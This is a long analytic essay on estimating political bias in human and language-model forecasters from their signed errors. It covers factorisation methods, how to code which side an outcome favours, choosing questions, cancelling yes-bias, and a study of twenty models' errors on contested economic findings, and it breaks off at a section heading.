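| Question | Charge | Carol's forecast | Carol's expected error | Dave's forecast | Dave's expected error |
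|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation rises under a Republican president | +1 | 0.70 | +0.20 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| It rains in Paris tomorrow | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| A Republican wins a governor's race | −1 | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.70 | +0.20 |
| Average | | | 0 | | 0 |

The raw errors average zero for both people, as they would for two forecasters with no bias. Side coding reverses the sign of the error on the governor's race, where "yes" favours the right, and leaves out the question about rain, which favours neither side. Carol's two remaining errors are then both +0.20, so her tilt is +0.20, and Dave's is −0.20.

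When charges differ in size, the more charged questions should count for more. The estimate that fits the errors best is

B = Σ(C × e) / Σ(C²)

where e is the signed error and the sums run over the questions. For Carol this gives (0.20 + 0 + 0.20) / (1 + 0 + 1) = 0.20, as before.

Having charges of both signs also protects the estimate against yes-bias, a tendency to overestimate the chance of whatever event a question asks about. If Carol added 0.10 to all three forecasts, her expected errors would be +0.30, +0.10 and −0.10. The raw average of +0.10 is her yes-bias, and the tilt is still (0.30 + 0.10) / 2 = +0.20. If "yes" had favoured the left on both political questions, the tilt would have been +0.30, and we couldn't have told how much of it was due to politics.

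### Estimating charges and biases together

The analyst does not know the charges in advance. Leonid proposes inferring the charges and the biases together from a long enough history of errors, using matrix factorisation or a closely related method, singular value decomposition.

The errors go into a table with a row for each forecaster and a column for each question. The method then fits a bias B for each forecaster and a charge C for each question, making the sum of (e − C × B)² over the whole table as small as possible. One way to do this is to guess the charges, calculate the best biases with the formula above, use those biases to calculate better charges, and repeat until the numbers stop changing. The procedure can skip empty cells, which is useful because forecasters rarely answer every question.

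Political scientists analyze votes in parliament in much the same way. *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model* (2012) builds on the standard model, in which a lawmaker's chance of voting yes depends on the lawmaker's position multiplied by the bill's polarity, plus a separate term for the bill's popularity. When popularity is high, nearly everyone votes yes whatever their politics.

Leonid's formula has no such term, but it needs one when outcomes are yes-or-no. Each event either happens or doesn't, so two people's actual errors on the same question can't have opposite signs, unlike the expected errors in the table. Suppose all three events happen. Carol's errors are −0.30, −0.50 and −0.70, and Dave's are −0.70, −0.50 and −0.30. The single pattern that best fits these six numbers is that both people were too low on everything, which gives them the same "bias". This pattern accounts for 90%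 of the total squared error, and the political difference between Carol and Dave is in the other 10%.

An analyst can fix this by first subtracting each question's average error. This leaves +0.20, 0 and −0.20 for Carol and the reverse for Dave, which is exactly the political pattern. But all the errors on a question include the same outcome, so subtracting their average also removes the outcome. The remainder depends only on the gap between Carol's forecasts and Dave's, and would be the same if none of the three events had happened.

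Disagreement among forecasters is enough to estimate the charges, even for questions that are still open, but to tell who is biased, the analyst has to use the errors, which depend on the outcomes. All three events happened, so Carol's tilt is (−0.30 + 0.70) / 2 = +0.20 and Dave's is −0.20. If the Democrat had won the governor's race instead, their tilts would have been −0.30 and −0.70. The gap between them is 0.40 in both cases, but the position of zero varies with chance in the outcomes, which takes many questions to average out.

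This matters for language models because they may all lean the same way. If a dozen models overrated the left by the same amount, subtracting the average error would erase the lean, and comparing the models with one another would not reveal it.

### Is the strongest pattern political?

A good fit doesn't determine the direction or size of the bias. Reversing the sign of every charge and every bias gives the same products, so putting Carol at +0.2 and Dave at −0.2 fits as well as putting Carol at −0.2 and Dave at +0.2. Doubling the charges and halving the biases doesn't change the products either. If each forecaster has two or more biases, rotating the axes to form new mixtures of those biases also leaves the fit unchanged.

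The largest working system of this kind is Community Notes, originally called Birdwatch, in which users of X (formerly Twitter) attach corrections to posts and rate each other's notes. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, wanted to find notes that people of different viewpoints consider helpful. They predict each rating as

rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

where μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, i(rater) is how lenient a rater is, i(note) is how helpful a note is once viewpoint has been allowed for, and the product of the two f terms is the match between the rater's viewpoint and the note's.

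The same equation would suit forecasts. Leniency becomes a forecaster's yes-bias, the note's own term becomes the surprise that everybody shared on a question, and the last product is charge times bias. Fitting the equation still doesn't automatically separate these effects. Like most such models, it penalizes large values to avoid overfitting sparse data, and Wojcik and colleagues set the penalty five times higher for the i terms than for the viewpoints. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) points out that this builds in an assumption about attribution. When support for a note is correlated with its raters' viewpoint, the model tends to attribute that support to the viewpoint and not to the note's helpfulness. That is sensible when the goal is to avoid publishing one-sided notes. In a bias test, the same settings could lead the model to attribute to politics some errors that yes-bias explains equally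 well, so a tilt that vanishes under a different penalty would be weak evidence of political bias.

Yes-bias is a competing explanation that has been observed in practice. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, calculated signed errors for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All three models overestimated the probability of "yes", by an average of 0.07 to 0.14, and their errors had a mean correlation of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the models behave like one oracle with some noise. Part of that correlation arises from subtracting the same outcomes from all three models' forecasts. Either way, someone who factorised these errors and called the strongest pattern political would almost certainly be wrong.

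Differences in general skill could also be mistaken for political bias. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), 24 models forecast events in simulated worlds, and their scores correlated with an index of general capability at 0.75 to 0.82 across the three sets of questions. Every model overestimated rare events. The models' average forecasts for these events ranged from 0.05 to 0.30, while the true probability averaged 0.015, and the more capable models overestimated less. If the rare events in a question set mostly favoured one party, weak models would look biased towards that party.

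Optimism can also produce forecasting errors that look like political bias. *OptimismBench* (2026) found a significant directional bias in all 16 models it tested. Fourteen were optimistic, and two, both from Anthropic, were pessimistic. The choice of model explained 35% of the variation and the subject area under 4%, which suggests a general habit more than opinions about particular subjects. A model that is optimistic about growth and jobs will overrate whichever party is in government. A habit of answering "no" can also look political, and probably did in the two models that Barmettler found rejected most Swiss referendum proposals.

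A pattern in forecasting errors may also mean nothing. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the Community Notes model to 212.9 million ratings with two viewpoint axes instead of one. In a separate test, they shuffled the ratings at random, and the two axes still split the variation between them 50/50. A better check than the split is whether an axis improves predictions of ratings the model hasn't seen. On real data, the typical prediction error fell from 0.377 with no axis to 0.309 with one and 0.290 with two, but a third axis lowered it only to 0.289. Anyone who factorises forecasting errors should run the same check.

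Andreou and Sirivianos interpret their main axis as left-right because raters divide along it on immigration, elections and climate. They also cite separate work that matched X's own axis to an independent left-right scale. But notes about guns and Israel fall on the opposite side from notes about climate and immigration, which isn't how the parties usually divide on these issues. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the other axis as trust in institutions.

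In some places, the main political axis isn't left-right. *Parapolitics and Roll-Call Voting in Colombia* (2025) analysed 136 votes by 147 senators between 2006 and 2010 and concluded that the main dimension was not best understood as left-right. A senator's position on it predicted moderately well whether they were involved in the "para-politics" scandal, which concerned politicians' links with paramilitary groups.

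The Community Notes data are also relevant to Leonid's claim in the comments that biases about the war in Ukraine are strongly correlated with biases about American domestic issues. If so, a test could detect a bias on Ukraine without asking about Ukraine. Andreou and Sirivianos estimated raters' positions without using any notes on Ukraine or Covid, and those positions helped to predict how the same people rated Ukraine notes. The main axis reduced the prediction error by only 0.031, and the other axis reduced it by a further 0.070. The division between the two axes was unstable in this fit, and rating a note is not the same as forecasting an event. With those reservations, the result supports Leonid's view that biases carry over between topics, but it is evidence against summarising them in one left-right number.

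### Forecasters of known party

The missing information has to come from outside the table of errors. Researchers who study parliaments face the same problem, and they usually solve it by fixing the positions of a few members whose politics are already known. *Bayesian spatial voting model to characterize the legislative behavior* (2021) calls these members anchors and requires one more anchor than there are dimensions, so a single left-right axis needs two. *B-Call* (2025) sets the direction of each vote separately, counting it as left-wing if a known left-wing group supported it, on average, at least as much as a known right-wing group did.

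The same approach would work for forecasts. If a few hundred people whose party is known also answer the questions, the charge of each question can be the Democrats' average forecast minus the Republicans'. This fixes the sign, because a positive charge means that Democrats expect "yes" more than Republicans do. It also gives the bias a unit, with a difference of 1 being the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican. If Democrats average 0.60 on a question and Republicans 0.40, the charge is 0.20, and a model with a bias of +0.5 should forecast 0.10 too high. An analyst who has these forecasts hardly needs factorisation, except to fill gaps or to look for biases other than the partisan one.

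The anchors have drawbacks. If the Democrats in the sample are also better forecasters, or more pessimistic, the charge will include that difference. Charge can also differ from side coding, because it depends on what partisans expect and side coding depends on which outcome helps a party. This can happen when people overestimate the outcomes they fear. For example, a Democrat who is terrified of losing an election may put the Republican's chance too high.

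Community Notes doesn't use anchors, but Wojcik and colleagues checked its output against party affiliation. They surveyed 15,935 Twitter users in April 2022, some of whom rated notes that the algorithm had scored highly. Nearly 80% of self-identified Democrats found these notes somewhat or extremely helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans. In an earlier survey, the algorithm had beaten simpler selection rules by about 10 percentage points among Republicans and 3 among Democrats. The viewpoint factor was evidently related to party, even though it was inferred without party data, but a large partisan gap remained. A factor inferred from forecasting errors alone could easily have the same weakness.

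### Correcting a new forecast

Once the bias and the charge are known, correcting a forecast takes one subtraction. For example, if Carol has a bias of +0.2 and gives a new question with charge +1 a probability of 0.70, her corrected forecast is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. This works before the question resolves, because forecasters' disagreement about it is enough to estimate its charge.

The formula fails for probabilities near 0 or 1. If Carol had said 0.10, the corrected probability would be −0.10. The bias can't stay the same size for events that are nearly certain or nearly impossible, so a usable version would need to shrink the correction for those events, for instance by using odds instead of probabilities.

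The correction also assumes that the bias is stable. *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025) makes explicit that subtracting the average of a central bank's recent errors assumes those errors are a reliable guide to the next one. This assumption is more doubtful for language models, because developers replace them frequently and their answers to political questionnaires change with the wording of the prompt and the apparent politics of the user. Nobody seems to have established whether forecasts change in the same way, but if they do, a bias estimated under one prompt may be the wrong amount to subtract under another.

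### Disagreements about values

Another LessWrong user objected that a lot of political disagreement is about values, not predictions, so a model could forecast perfectly and still take a side.

Leonid agreed that nobody can prove it wrong to regard income inequality as good or bad in itself, but replied that most arguments about inequality are about its social consequences, and that the bias shows up in those arguments. A model without political bias should be able to correctly describe the effect of inequality on growth or crime, and would have no reasoned answer to whether inequality is bad in itself.

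People do seem to argue about consequences most of the time, but the reply's step from consequences to forecasts is too quick. A claim about consequences is about the difference something makes, whereas a forecasting question is only about what will happen. Two people can both correctly predict that crime will fall next year and still disagree about whether lower inequality caused the fall. Resolved questions test such causal beliefs indirectly at best.

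The objector also doubted that correcting beliefs would achieve much. Someone who favours inequality has a motive to believe that it has good effects, and if forced to give up one such belief will probably have others ready. If political beliefs work this way, forecasts are more useful for measuring bias, because a forecaster's errors would reflect their values, but less useful for correcting it, because the errors can be removed without changing the values.

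The objection therefore limits what a tilt can represent but doesn't make the tilt invalid. On pure questions of value, a test needs some standard other than outcomes. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) suggests choosing the answer with the highest level of approval that all sides can reach simultaneously. *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible* (2025) argues that true neutrality is neither fully attainable nor always desirable. If so, a model will favour some people's values over others' however well it forecasts.

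### Measuring a bias and training it away

Leonid wants to remove political bias from models as well as measure it, and these are separate problems. Subtracting Carol's bias from her forecast makes the forecast more accurate but doesn't change Carol. Likewise, correcting a language model's forecasts doesn't change the model. Most of what people get from a chatbot is text, and since one can't subtract 0.20 from text, removing the bias from it requires changing the model.

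Researchers already have methods for finding and reducing political bias in language models. In *Steering Towards Fairness*, Nadeem, Dras and Naseem do this by comparing the internal activity of models such as Mistral and DeepSeek on contrasting pairs of political prompts. Their framework uses the Political Compass Test, so it depends on that test's definition of neutrality. Bias measured on resolved forecasting questions would give such methods a better-founded target, but training a model to meet that target would not necessarily make its essays more balanced.

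A developer who trains a model to have zero tilt could produce one that overrates the left on domestic questions and underrates it by the same amount on foreign ones. Rewarding accuracy is safer because the Brier score penalises both errors. In either case, a fair test needs new questions that resolve after training ends.

The LessWrong objector expected political factions to fight over which questions go into the set and whether official statistics can settle them. The factions would have much more reason to do so if the result were used to train a widely used model, because it would then determine how that model behaves.

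## Choosing the questions and deciding which side each outcome favours

To calculate a tilt, a researcher has to choose a set of questions and decide which outcome of each one favours the left. Both choices can change the result, so a biased researcher could use either to get the answer they want.

### What it means to favour a side

An outcome can help a party win or keep power, please its supporters, or confirm what those supporters believe. An election result that does one of these usually does all three, but almost any other kind of outcome can do one without the others.

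| Outcome | Which party does it help? | Whose supporters does it please? | Whose beliefs does it confirm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Democrat wins a Senate race | Democrats | Democrats | Democrats, if they expected to win |
| Inflation rises under a Republican president | Probably Democrats, if voters blame the president | Hardly anyone, because everybody pays the higher prices | Democrats who said his policies would raise prices |
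| A court rules against that president | Unclear | Democrats | Depends on the belief |

The court ruling is the hardest to code. Democrats would welcome it, but it might help Republicans at the next election by removing an unpopular policy. It would also confirm the belief that the president breaks the law while counting against the belief that the courts no longer restrain him. The same person can hold both beliefs.

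Suppose Erin, a left-leaning forecaster, is too hopeful about Democratic candidates and too gloomy about Republican presidents. She overestimates the chances of the Democrat winning the Senate race and of inflation rising by 0.10 each. She underestimates the chance of the ruling by 0.10 because she thinks the courts have given in. All of these errors come from her politics. If a researcher codes the questions by what pleases Democrats, the inflation question is excluded, the other two expected errors are +0.10 and −0.10, and her expected tilt is zero. If the researcher codes them by what Erin's side believes, the error on the ruling changes sign and her expected tilt is +0.10.

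Under benefit coding, an outcome favours the side that gains from it or wants it. Under vindication coding, it favours the side whose view of the world it confirms.

Forecasting sites have many questions on which the two codings disagree. *Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tracked nine of them, including whether Trump will retain executive power past 2028. Benefit coding assigns that outcome to the right because Trump would gain from it, even though the people who warn about it are mainly his opponents. A left-leaning forecaster could overpredict both this and Democratic election wins, and the errors would cancel under benefit coding.

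Clemm von Hohenberg (2023), in *Truth and Bias, Left and Right*, collected some evidence on how often the two codings agree. In this study, 385 American raters, balanced by ideology, judged random subsets of 80 news items, giving about 48 ratings per item. They had to assume that an item was accurate, then say whether it was more favourable to liberals or conservatives, and whether it was more consistent with liberals' or conservatives' beliefs. The item averages were highly correlated, both between the two questions and between the two websites that supplied the raters (0.80 to 0.96). So benefit and vindication mostly agree for news stories, though they could still conflict on a minority of items. A researcher can code every question both ways and report two tilts, which would reveal that a forecaster like Erin exaggerates the left's fears as well as its hopes.

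### Four ways to assign a side

The simplest method is a written rule, such as coding every Democratic victory as 1. *LLM Generated Distribution-Based Prediction of US Electoral Results, Part I* (2024) compares models' state-by-state election predictions with the results, and reports that the models generally favoured Democrats in swing states. Applying such a rule takes no judgement, but it only works when a question names a party. To extend it to bills or economic figures, somebody has to make a political judgement about which side each outcome favours. A test that uses only elections avoids this problem, but it would miss Erin's errors about inflation and the courts.

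*Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues, 2026) applies an equally simple rule to the war in Ukraine. It uses 65 prediction-market questions about who will control a town by a given date, codes a successful capture as outcome 1, and measures bias as the average of p − y. A positive average means the model leans towards the attacker. Someone would still have to decide whether overrating Russia's advance is a left-wing or a right-wing error.

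Where no rule works, people from both parties can judge which side each outcome favours, as Clemm von Hohenberg's raters did. They shouldn't see the actual outcome or the model's forecast. If a government shutdown ends up hurting the party that started it, a rater who knows this may judge the question differently from one who doesn't. The method assumes that the two sides' misjudgements roughly cancel, which requires giving the parties equal weight. Bright Line Watch, a survey of political scientists that the post on democratic decline recommends over prediction markets, has 8.5 Democrats for every Republican. A plain average of such a panel would mostly reflect what Democrats think. Averaging each party separately and then averaging the two results gives the parties equal weight, but it doesn't help if the Republicans in the sample are untypical.

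Coders can probably judge reasonably well which side an outcome favours. Kamdar, Ray and Ulate (2026), in *We Think That They Think*, asked American consumers about their own and other people's inflation expectations, and found that consumers correctly understand the direction of the partisan gap.

Panels of language models are cheaper, and researchers have already used one to code economic findings, but the models may share the bias under test. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) had four models label 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos as positive, negative or neutral. The models labelled each statement five times, once with no party named and once with it attributed to each of four parties. Naming the Greens raised the probability of a "positive" label by 13.9 percentage points, and naming the far-right FPÖ raised the probability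 of a "negative" one by 17.2 points. Naming the centre-left or centre-right party also had an effect, whereas in the original experiment with human coders only naming the Greens or the FPÖ did.

The result suggests that a model may code partly by a party's reputation, although the models date from 2024 and a reader might reasonably interpret a vague sentence in light of who wrote it. If a left-leaning panel codes growth, peace and falling crime as good for the left because it associates the left with good things, a model that is only optimistic will appear left-leaning. Swapping the parties in the question would test for this, since the panel's code should reverse. Hiding the party names won't help, because the side that inflation favours depends on who is president.

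The remaining method is to measure how far the predictions of left-leaning and right-leaning forecasters diverge. Leonid proposes this measure, called political charge, in *Political alignment of LLMs*. If left-leaning forecasters give rising inflation a higher probability than right-leaning ones do, a "yes" counts as left-favoured. This is a form of vindication coding that doesn't require anyone to guess what each side believes.

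Democrats and Republicans can have very different expectations about inflation. MNI's *US DATA* reported in June 2025 that Democrats in the University of Michigan's consumer survey expected prices to rise by 10.1% over the following year, independents by 7.5% and Republicans by 1.5% (all three-month averages). The gap also changes direction. Brookings' *Political party affiliation and inflation expectations* shows that under President Biden, in 2021 and 2022, Republicans' expectations rose sharply while Democrats' stayed virtually flat. When DiGiuseppe, Garriga and Kern (2025), in *Partisan Bias in Inflation Expectations*, surveyed the same people before and after the 2024 election, Democrats' expectations had risen. Expectations can also change a lot within one presidency. Axios' *Consumers are deeply worried about inflation* reported in May 2026 that Republicans' long-run inflation expectations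 had more than doubled since February 2025. A researcher therefore has to measure the partisan gap when the model makes its forecast and can't reuse last year's figure.

This method assumes that politics causes the gap between Democrats and Republicans. But the two groups also differ in age, income and where they live, and some people may use a survey to complain about the president. The outcomes, not the gap, will show which side is wrong.

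A party rule seems best for elections, and the observed gap for other questions that enough partisans have forecast. Coders from both parties can code the rest. A panel of models is hard to justify as the only coder in a test of whether models are politically biased.

### Fights over questions and statistics

The LessWrong commenter who doubted official statistics gave inflation as an example. The natural source of data on whether inflation rises under the Trump administration is the administration itself, and the commenter noted that it had already fired labour statisticians over unemployment figures it disliked.

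Leonid answered that forecasting questions name their source in the fine print and forecasters adjust to it. The commenter replied that the question then becomes whether the administration will *say* that inflation rose. People who expect Trump to drive up inflation are also more likely to expect him to manipulate the figures, so the two beliefs push their forecasts in opposite directions and hide the bias. Leonid responded that the effects are unlikely to cancel exactly, and that a question where they nearly cancel has a charge close to zero. The method would still work but would need more questions.

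This is correct, but it could require many extra questions. Suppose left-leaning forecasters put the chance of a real rise in inflation 0.20 higher than right-leaning ones do, but their distrust of the statistics reduces the difference by 0.15. The charge falls from 0.20 to 0.05. The precision of the bias estimate depends on the sum of the squared charges, so a researcher would need 16 times as many such questions for the same precision.

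Leonid's answer also doesn't cover the case where a government does manipulate the figures. Suppose inflation actually rises half the time but official statistics show a rise only 40% of the time. A model that forecasts the economy perfectly and assumes the statistics are accurate would forecast 0.50 and get a tilt of +0.10. Strictly speaking, this is an error, since the question was about the official figure, but calling it left-wing bias would be misleading.

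Using a source outside government helps but can create other problems. The territorial questions in the study by Khandoga and colleagues resolved according to front-line updates from the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, and DeepState, a Ukrainian mapping project. Khandoga and colleagues note that these are expert assessments, not direct observations. In some versions of the experiment, the models also read material from both organisations, so they were partly predicting what their own sources would say next.

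A model can also make a large error that has nothing to do with politics if it misses a detail in a question's resolution criteria. One Metaculus question about an American civil war requires at least 500 combat deaths within six months, and counts them only if the president has invoked the Insurrection Act. The post on democratic decline reports that a suggested change of criteria moved a market on whether the US would remain a liberal democracy by 18 percentage points. (A commenter disputed the post's figures for a different market.)

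The commenter gave several reasons why a faction might want a model to keep a false belief. Someone may oppose a policy for one reason while most people oppose it for a different, mistaken reason. Correcting that mistake would make the model less hostile to the policy, so that person will resist any question that tests it. If a model is already about as hostile to something as it can be, its opponents can only lose from further questions. And a person who has taken a bribe to oppose something won't want anyone to test the reason given for it in public.

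Leonid replied that banning a topic wouldn't protect a bias on it, because biases on different topics are correlated. The commenter answered that factions would then form alliances to attack whole clusters of questions. The commenter's argument is stronger, especially since the Community Notes data suggest that left-right bias is only weakly correlated with bias on Ukraine.

A faction that chooses the questions can hide a real bias more easily than it can create a false one. A calibrated forecaster's errors average out to about zero on any set of questions, provided that whoever chose the set knew nothing relevant that the forecaster didn't. If a model's training data end in January and a faction chooses the questions in June, the faction can pick those on which events since January have made its favoured outcome more likely. Choosing after the outcomes are known can distort the result even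 more. Suppose a model gives the left-favoured outcome a probability of 0.50 on each of twenty questions, and that outcome occurs on ten, for a tilt of zero. If a faction can drop five of those ten, the left-favoured outcome occurs on only 5 of the remaining 15, and the tilt becomes 0.50 − 0.33 = +0.17.

### Fixing the choices in advance

A researcher can remove much of this discretion by sampling questions from an existing pool according to a fixed rule. Research on fake news suggests that the choice of items can affect the result. Clemm von Hohenberg reanalysed an experiment with 24 headlines, in which Clinton supporters had been better than Trump supporters at telling true from false. The reanalysis drew 16 of the headlines at random 500 times, keeping the same balance of true, false, pro-Democratic and pro-Republican items. Clinton supporters had a significant advantage in only 49.2%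 of the draws. For a new study, Clemm von Hohenberg registered a sampling procedure in advance and drew 40 items from 775,282 Google News articles and 40 from 710 fact-checked stories.

A fixed rule for selecting questions stops the researcher from picking those that favour one side, but it doesn't remove any skew in the pool of available questions. Ohio State's *Conservatives more susceptible to believing falsehoods* (2021) describes a study that selected ten true and ten false viral political stories every two weeks. Far more of the false stories supported conservative positions, which gave conservatives more chances to be misled. In Clemm von Hohenberg's data, the differences between liberals and conservatives tended to disappear when the items were politically balanced.

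Pools of forecasting questions can be lopsided too. In six of the nine questions in the post on democratic decline, "yes" is the outcome Trump's critics warn about, such as an attempt at a third term. "No" is that outcome in only one question, and the other two, about civil war, are hard to assign to either side. Under vindication coding, a model that merely overestimates the chance of unlikely events would look left-leaning on this set. Researchers should report how the pool divides between the parties and recalculate the tilt on a balanced subset.

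They should also publish the questions, resolution sources and side codes before any question resolves. This matters most for ambiguous cases like the court ruling. If ten questions could each be coded for either side, there are 1,024 possible codings, and someone who already knows the errors can always find one that gives a tilt in the direction they want. Pretesting the questions helps identify ambiguous cases. Pennycook, Binnendyk and colleagues recommend pretesting headlines in *A Practical Guide to Doing Behavioral Research on Fake News and Misinformation*, and report their own pretest of 224.

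### Asking in both directions

Yes-bias needs a different remedy, because a fixed sample can still have more questions on which "yes" favours the left. Researchers also can't subtract a standard amount to correct for it, because the bias varies between models. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". It also cites *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which tested 37,975 variations of questions and found that models leaned towards "no" in English.

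The solution is to ask each question both ways. Let L be the model's forecast when the question is about the left-favoured outcome, and R its forecast when the question is about the right-favoured one. If yes-bias adds the same amount to both answers, then

yes-bias = (L + R − 1) / 2

combined forecast for the left-favoured outcome = (L + 1 − R) / 2

Suppose three models forecast a large number of evenly matched races between a Democrat and a Republican, and each party wins half of them.

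| Model | "Will the Democrat win?" (L) | "Will the Republican win?" (R) | Yes-bias | Combined forecast | Tilt from L alone | Tilt from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says yes too easily | 0.60 | 0.60 | +0.10 | 0.50 | +0.10 | 0 |
| Overrates Democrats | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Does both | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.10 | 0.60 | +0.20 | +0.10 |

From the first question alone, we can't tell whether a model says yes too easily or overrates Democrats. Using both questions cancels the bias toward yes and leaves the political error.

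Adding the two answers and subtracting 1 instead isolates yes-bias and discards the political error, so a model that overrates Democrats and underrates Republicans by the same amount gets a perfect score of zero. *OptimismBench* measures optimism this way, with "success" and "failure" in place of the two parties. A model that gives success 70% and failure 30% when the true chance is 50% is too optimistic but scores zero. The benchmark's results, which range from +16.6 points for GLM-4.7-flash to −7.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, are therefore better evidence of a tendency to give high or low probabilities than of optimism.

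In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) use the same sum to test whether forecasts are logically consistent. A pair of forecasts fails if it is at least as inconsistent as giving the Republicans and Democrats a combined 110% chance of winning the presidency. A political test should copy two of their precautions. They ask the model the two questions separately, and they have another model reject pairs whose resolution rules aren't true opposites. For example, "Will the Republican win?" is not the opposite of "Will the Democrat win?" if an independent has a chance.

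Khandoga and colleagues also reversed their territorial questions, asking whether Russia would fail to capture a place. For a model whose training data already included the outcomes, contradictory answers ran 47 to 1 in one direction. Its forecasts apparently moved below the market price whether the question was about capture or failure. Khandoga and colleagues attribute this to the English-language news, which they consider stronger evidence against failure than for capture. A tendency to answer "no" would produce the same pattern, and combining the two answers would remove it.

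The yes-bias doesn't fully cancel for very unlikely events, because a probability can't exceed 1. If an event has a true chance of 2%, a model with a yes-bias might give it 5% and give its opposite 99%, which implies a 1% chance of the event. The combined forecast is (0.05 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.03, which is too high. If most of the unlikely events in a set favour one party, asking in both directions will reduce the false tilt but not eliminate it.

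## Tests against published economic findings

Researchers can look for one-sided errors without waiting for future events by asking a model about known results that suit one political side better than the other, and economics has many of these. For example, supporters of free markets expect a higher minimum wage to reduce employment, while supporters of government intervention mostly don't, and economists have estimated the effect in particular places and years. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared 20 models' predictions with estimates like these. Their study is the closest to a controlled test of whether a model's factual errors favor one political side.

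### From journal articles to contested findings

The questions come from a dataset that the same group built earlier for *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025). The group started with 5,006 working papers later published in eight leading economics and finance journals. GPT-5 mini read each paper three times, and the researchers kept the causal claims that it extracted at least twice. Three other models then scored the claims for quality, which removed another 27.3% and left 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers. Each finding consists of a treatment, an outcome, a description of the setting and one of four results: the treatment increased the outcome, decreased it, had no significant effect, or had mixed effects.

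Lee and colleagues identified the politically contested findings by asking four models (a GPT, a Claude, a Qwen and a Grok) which result an economic liberal and an economic conservative would each expect. They gave the models each paper's title and setting but not its result. A finding counted as contested if the models' majority answer for the liberal differed from their majority answer for the conservative. The effect of a corporate tax rate on business investment is contested, unlike the effect of an oil price shock on inflation.

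The procedure produced 1,056 contested findings. In 178 of them, the published result matched neither side's expectation, so they can't show which side a model favours. Of the other 878 findings, 507 (57.7%) supported the interventionist expectation and 371 supported the market one. Lee and colleagues call these intervention-truth and market-truth items.

Two economics professors reviewed a sample of 126 classifications and accepted 93.6% and 98.35% of them, respectively. But they saw the models' classifications before judging them, and people are more likely to accept a plausible label than to come up with the same one themselves.

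### Two measures of one-sided error

Each tested model read the setting, the treatment and the outcome, and had to choose one of the four results. Lee and colleagues then calculated two numbers:

accuracy gap = accuracy on intervention-truth items − accuracy on market-truth items

directional error score = 100 × (intervention-leaning errors − market-leaning errors) / all errors

An intervention-leaning error is one where the study supported the market expectation and the model gave the interventionist one. A wrong answer that matches neither side counts only towards the total. Here are two invented models on a set of 20 findings:

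| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on 12 intervention-truth items | 9 (75%) | 9 (75%) |
| Correct on 8 market-truth items | 4 (50%) | 6 (75%) |
| Accuracy gap | +25 points | 0 |
| Intervention-leaning errors | 3 | 2 |
| Market-leaning errors | 2 | 3 |
| Errors that match neither side | 2 | 0 |
| Directional error score | 100 × (3 − 2) / 7 = +14.3 | 100 × (2 − 3) / 5 = −20 |

Model B is equally accurate on both kinds of item but has a negative error score, because the set has more items on which an error can lean toward the market side. The real set is uneven in the same way, so a model that was equally accurate on both kinds of item would score −15.5 if all its errors matched the other side's view.

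The directional error score is closely related to tilt. If an intervention-leaning error counts as +1, a market-leaning error as −1 and everything else as 0, the average over all items is a tilt, with intervention treated as left-leaning. Model A's tilt is (3 − 2) / 20 = +0.05.

### A large gap and a small tilt

Seventeen of the 20 models were more accurate on intervention-truth items than on market-truth items. Closed models averaged 72.5% on intervention-truth items and 64.1% on market-truth items, a gap of 8.5 points when calculated from unrounded averages. Open models averaged 66.1% and 51.9%, a gap of 14.2 points. The last column below shows an approximate tilt for ten of the models, calculated from the published figures.

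| Model | Intervention-truth accuracy | Market-truth accuracy | Gap (points) | Directional error score | Approximate tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 65.5% | 48.2% | +17.2 | +6.3 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.4% | 64.2% | +10.2 | +0.8 | 0.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.6% | 55.8% | +12.8 | +6.2 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.6% | 69.5% | −0.9 | −5.9 | −0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 71.7% | −3.3 | −10.2 | −0.03 |
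| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% | 83.0% | −0.4 | −7.3 | −0.01 |
| Grok 3 mini | 81.1% | 64.4% | +16.6 | +14.5 | +0.04 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 77.1% | 75.5% | +1.6 | −3.9 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.5% | 58.2% | +17.3 | +12.5 | +0.04 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 75.5% | 55.3% | +20.3 | +16.9 | +0.06 |

The three exceptions, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, are among the newer models, and Lee and colleagues report that the gap has tended to shrink with later releases. With 878 questions, a single model's gap has a margin of error of about six points either way, so these three results are compatible with no gap and don't establish a bias towards markets.

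The tilts are much smaller than the gaps. The average closed model made about 8 more intervention-leaning than market-leaning errors on the 878 items, for a tilt of about +0.01. The average open model made about 22 more, for a tilt of +0.025. Lee and colleagues similarly report that 59.5% of the predictions that matched one side or the other were interventionist, against 57.7% of the published results. Unequal accuracy can arise without bias. Someone who ignored the questions and answered "intervention" at random 57.7% of the time would have an expected gap of 15.4 points and an expected tilt of zero.

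On average, the models overpredict interventionist results only slightly, and the headline gaps make this lean look larger than it is. A few models, such as Qwen 3 8B, lean more strongly.

### Checks on the gap

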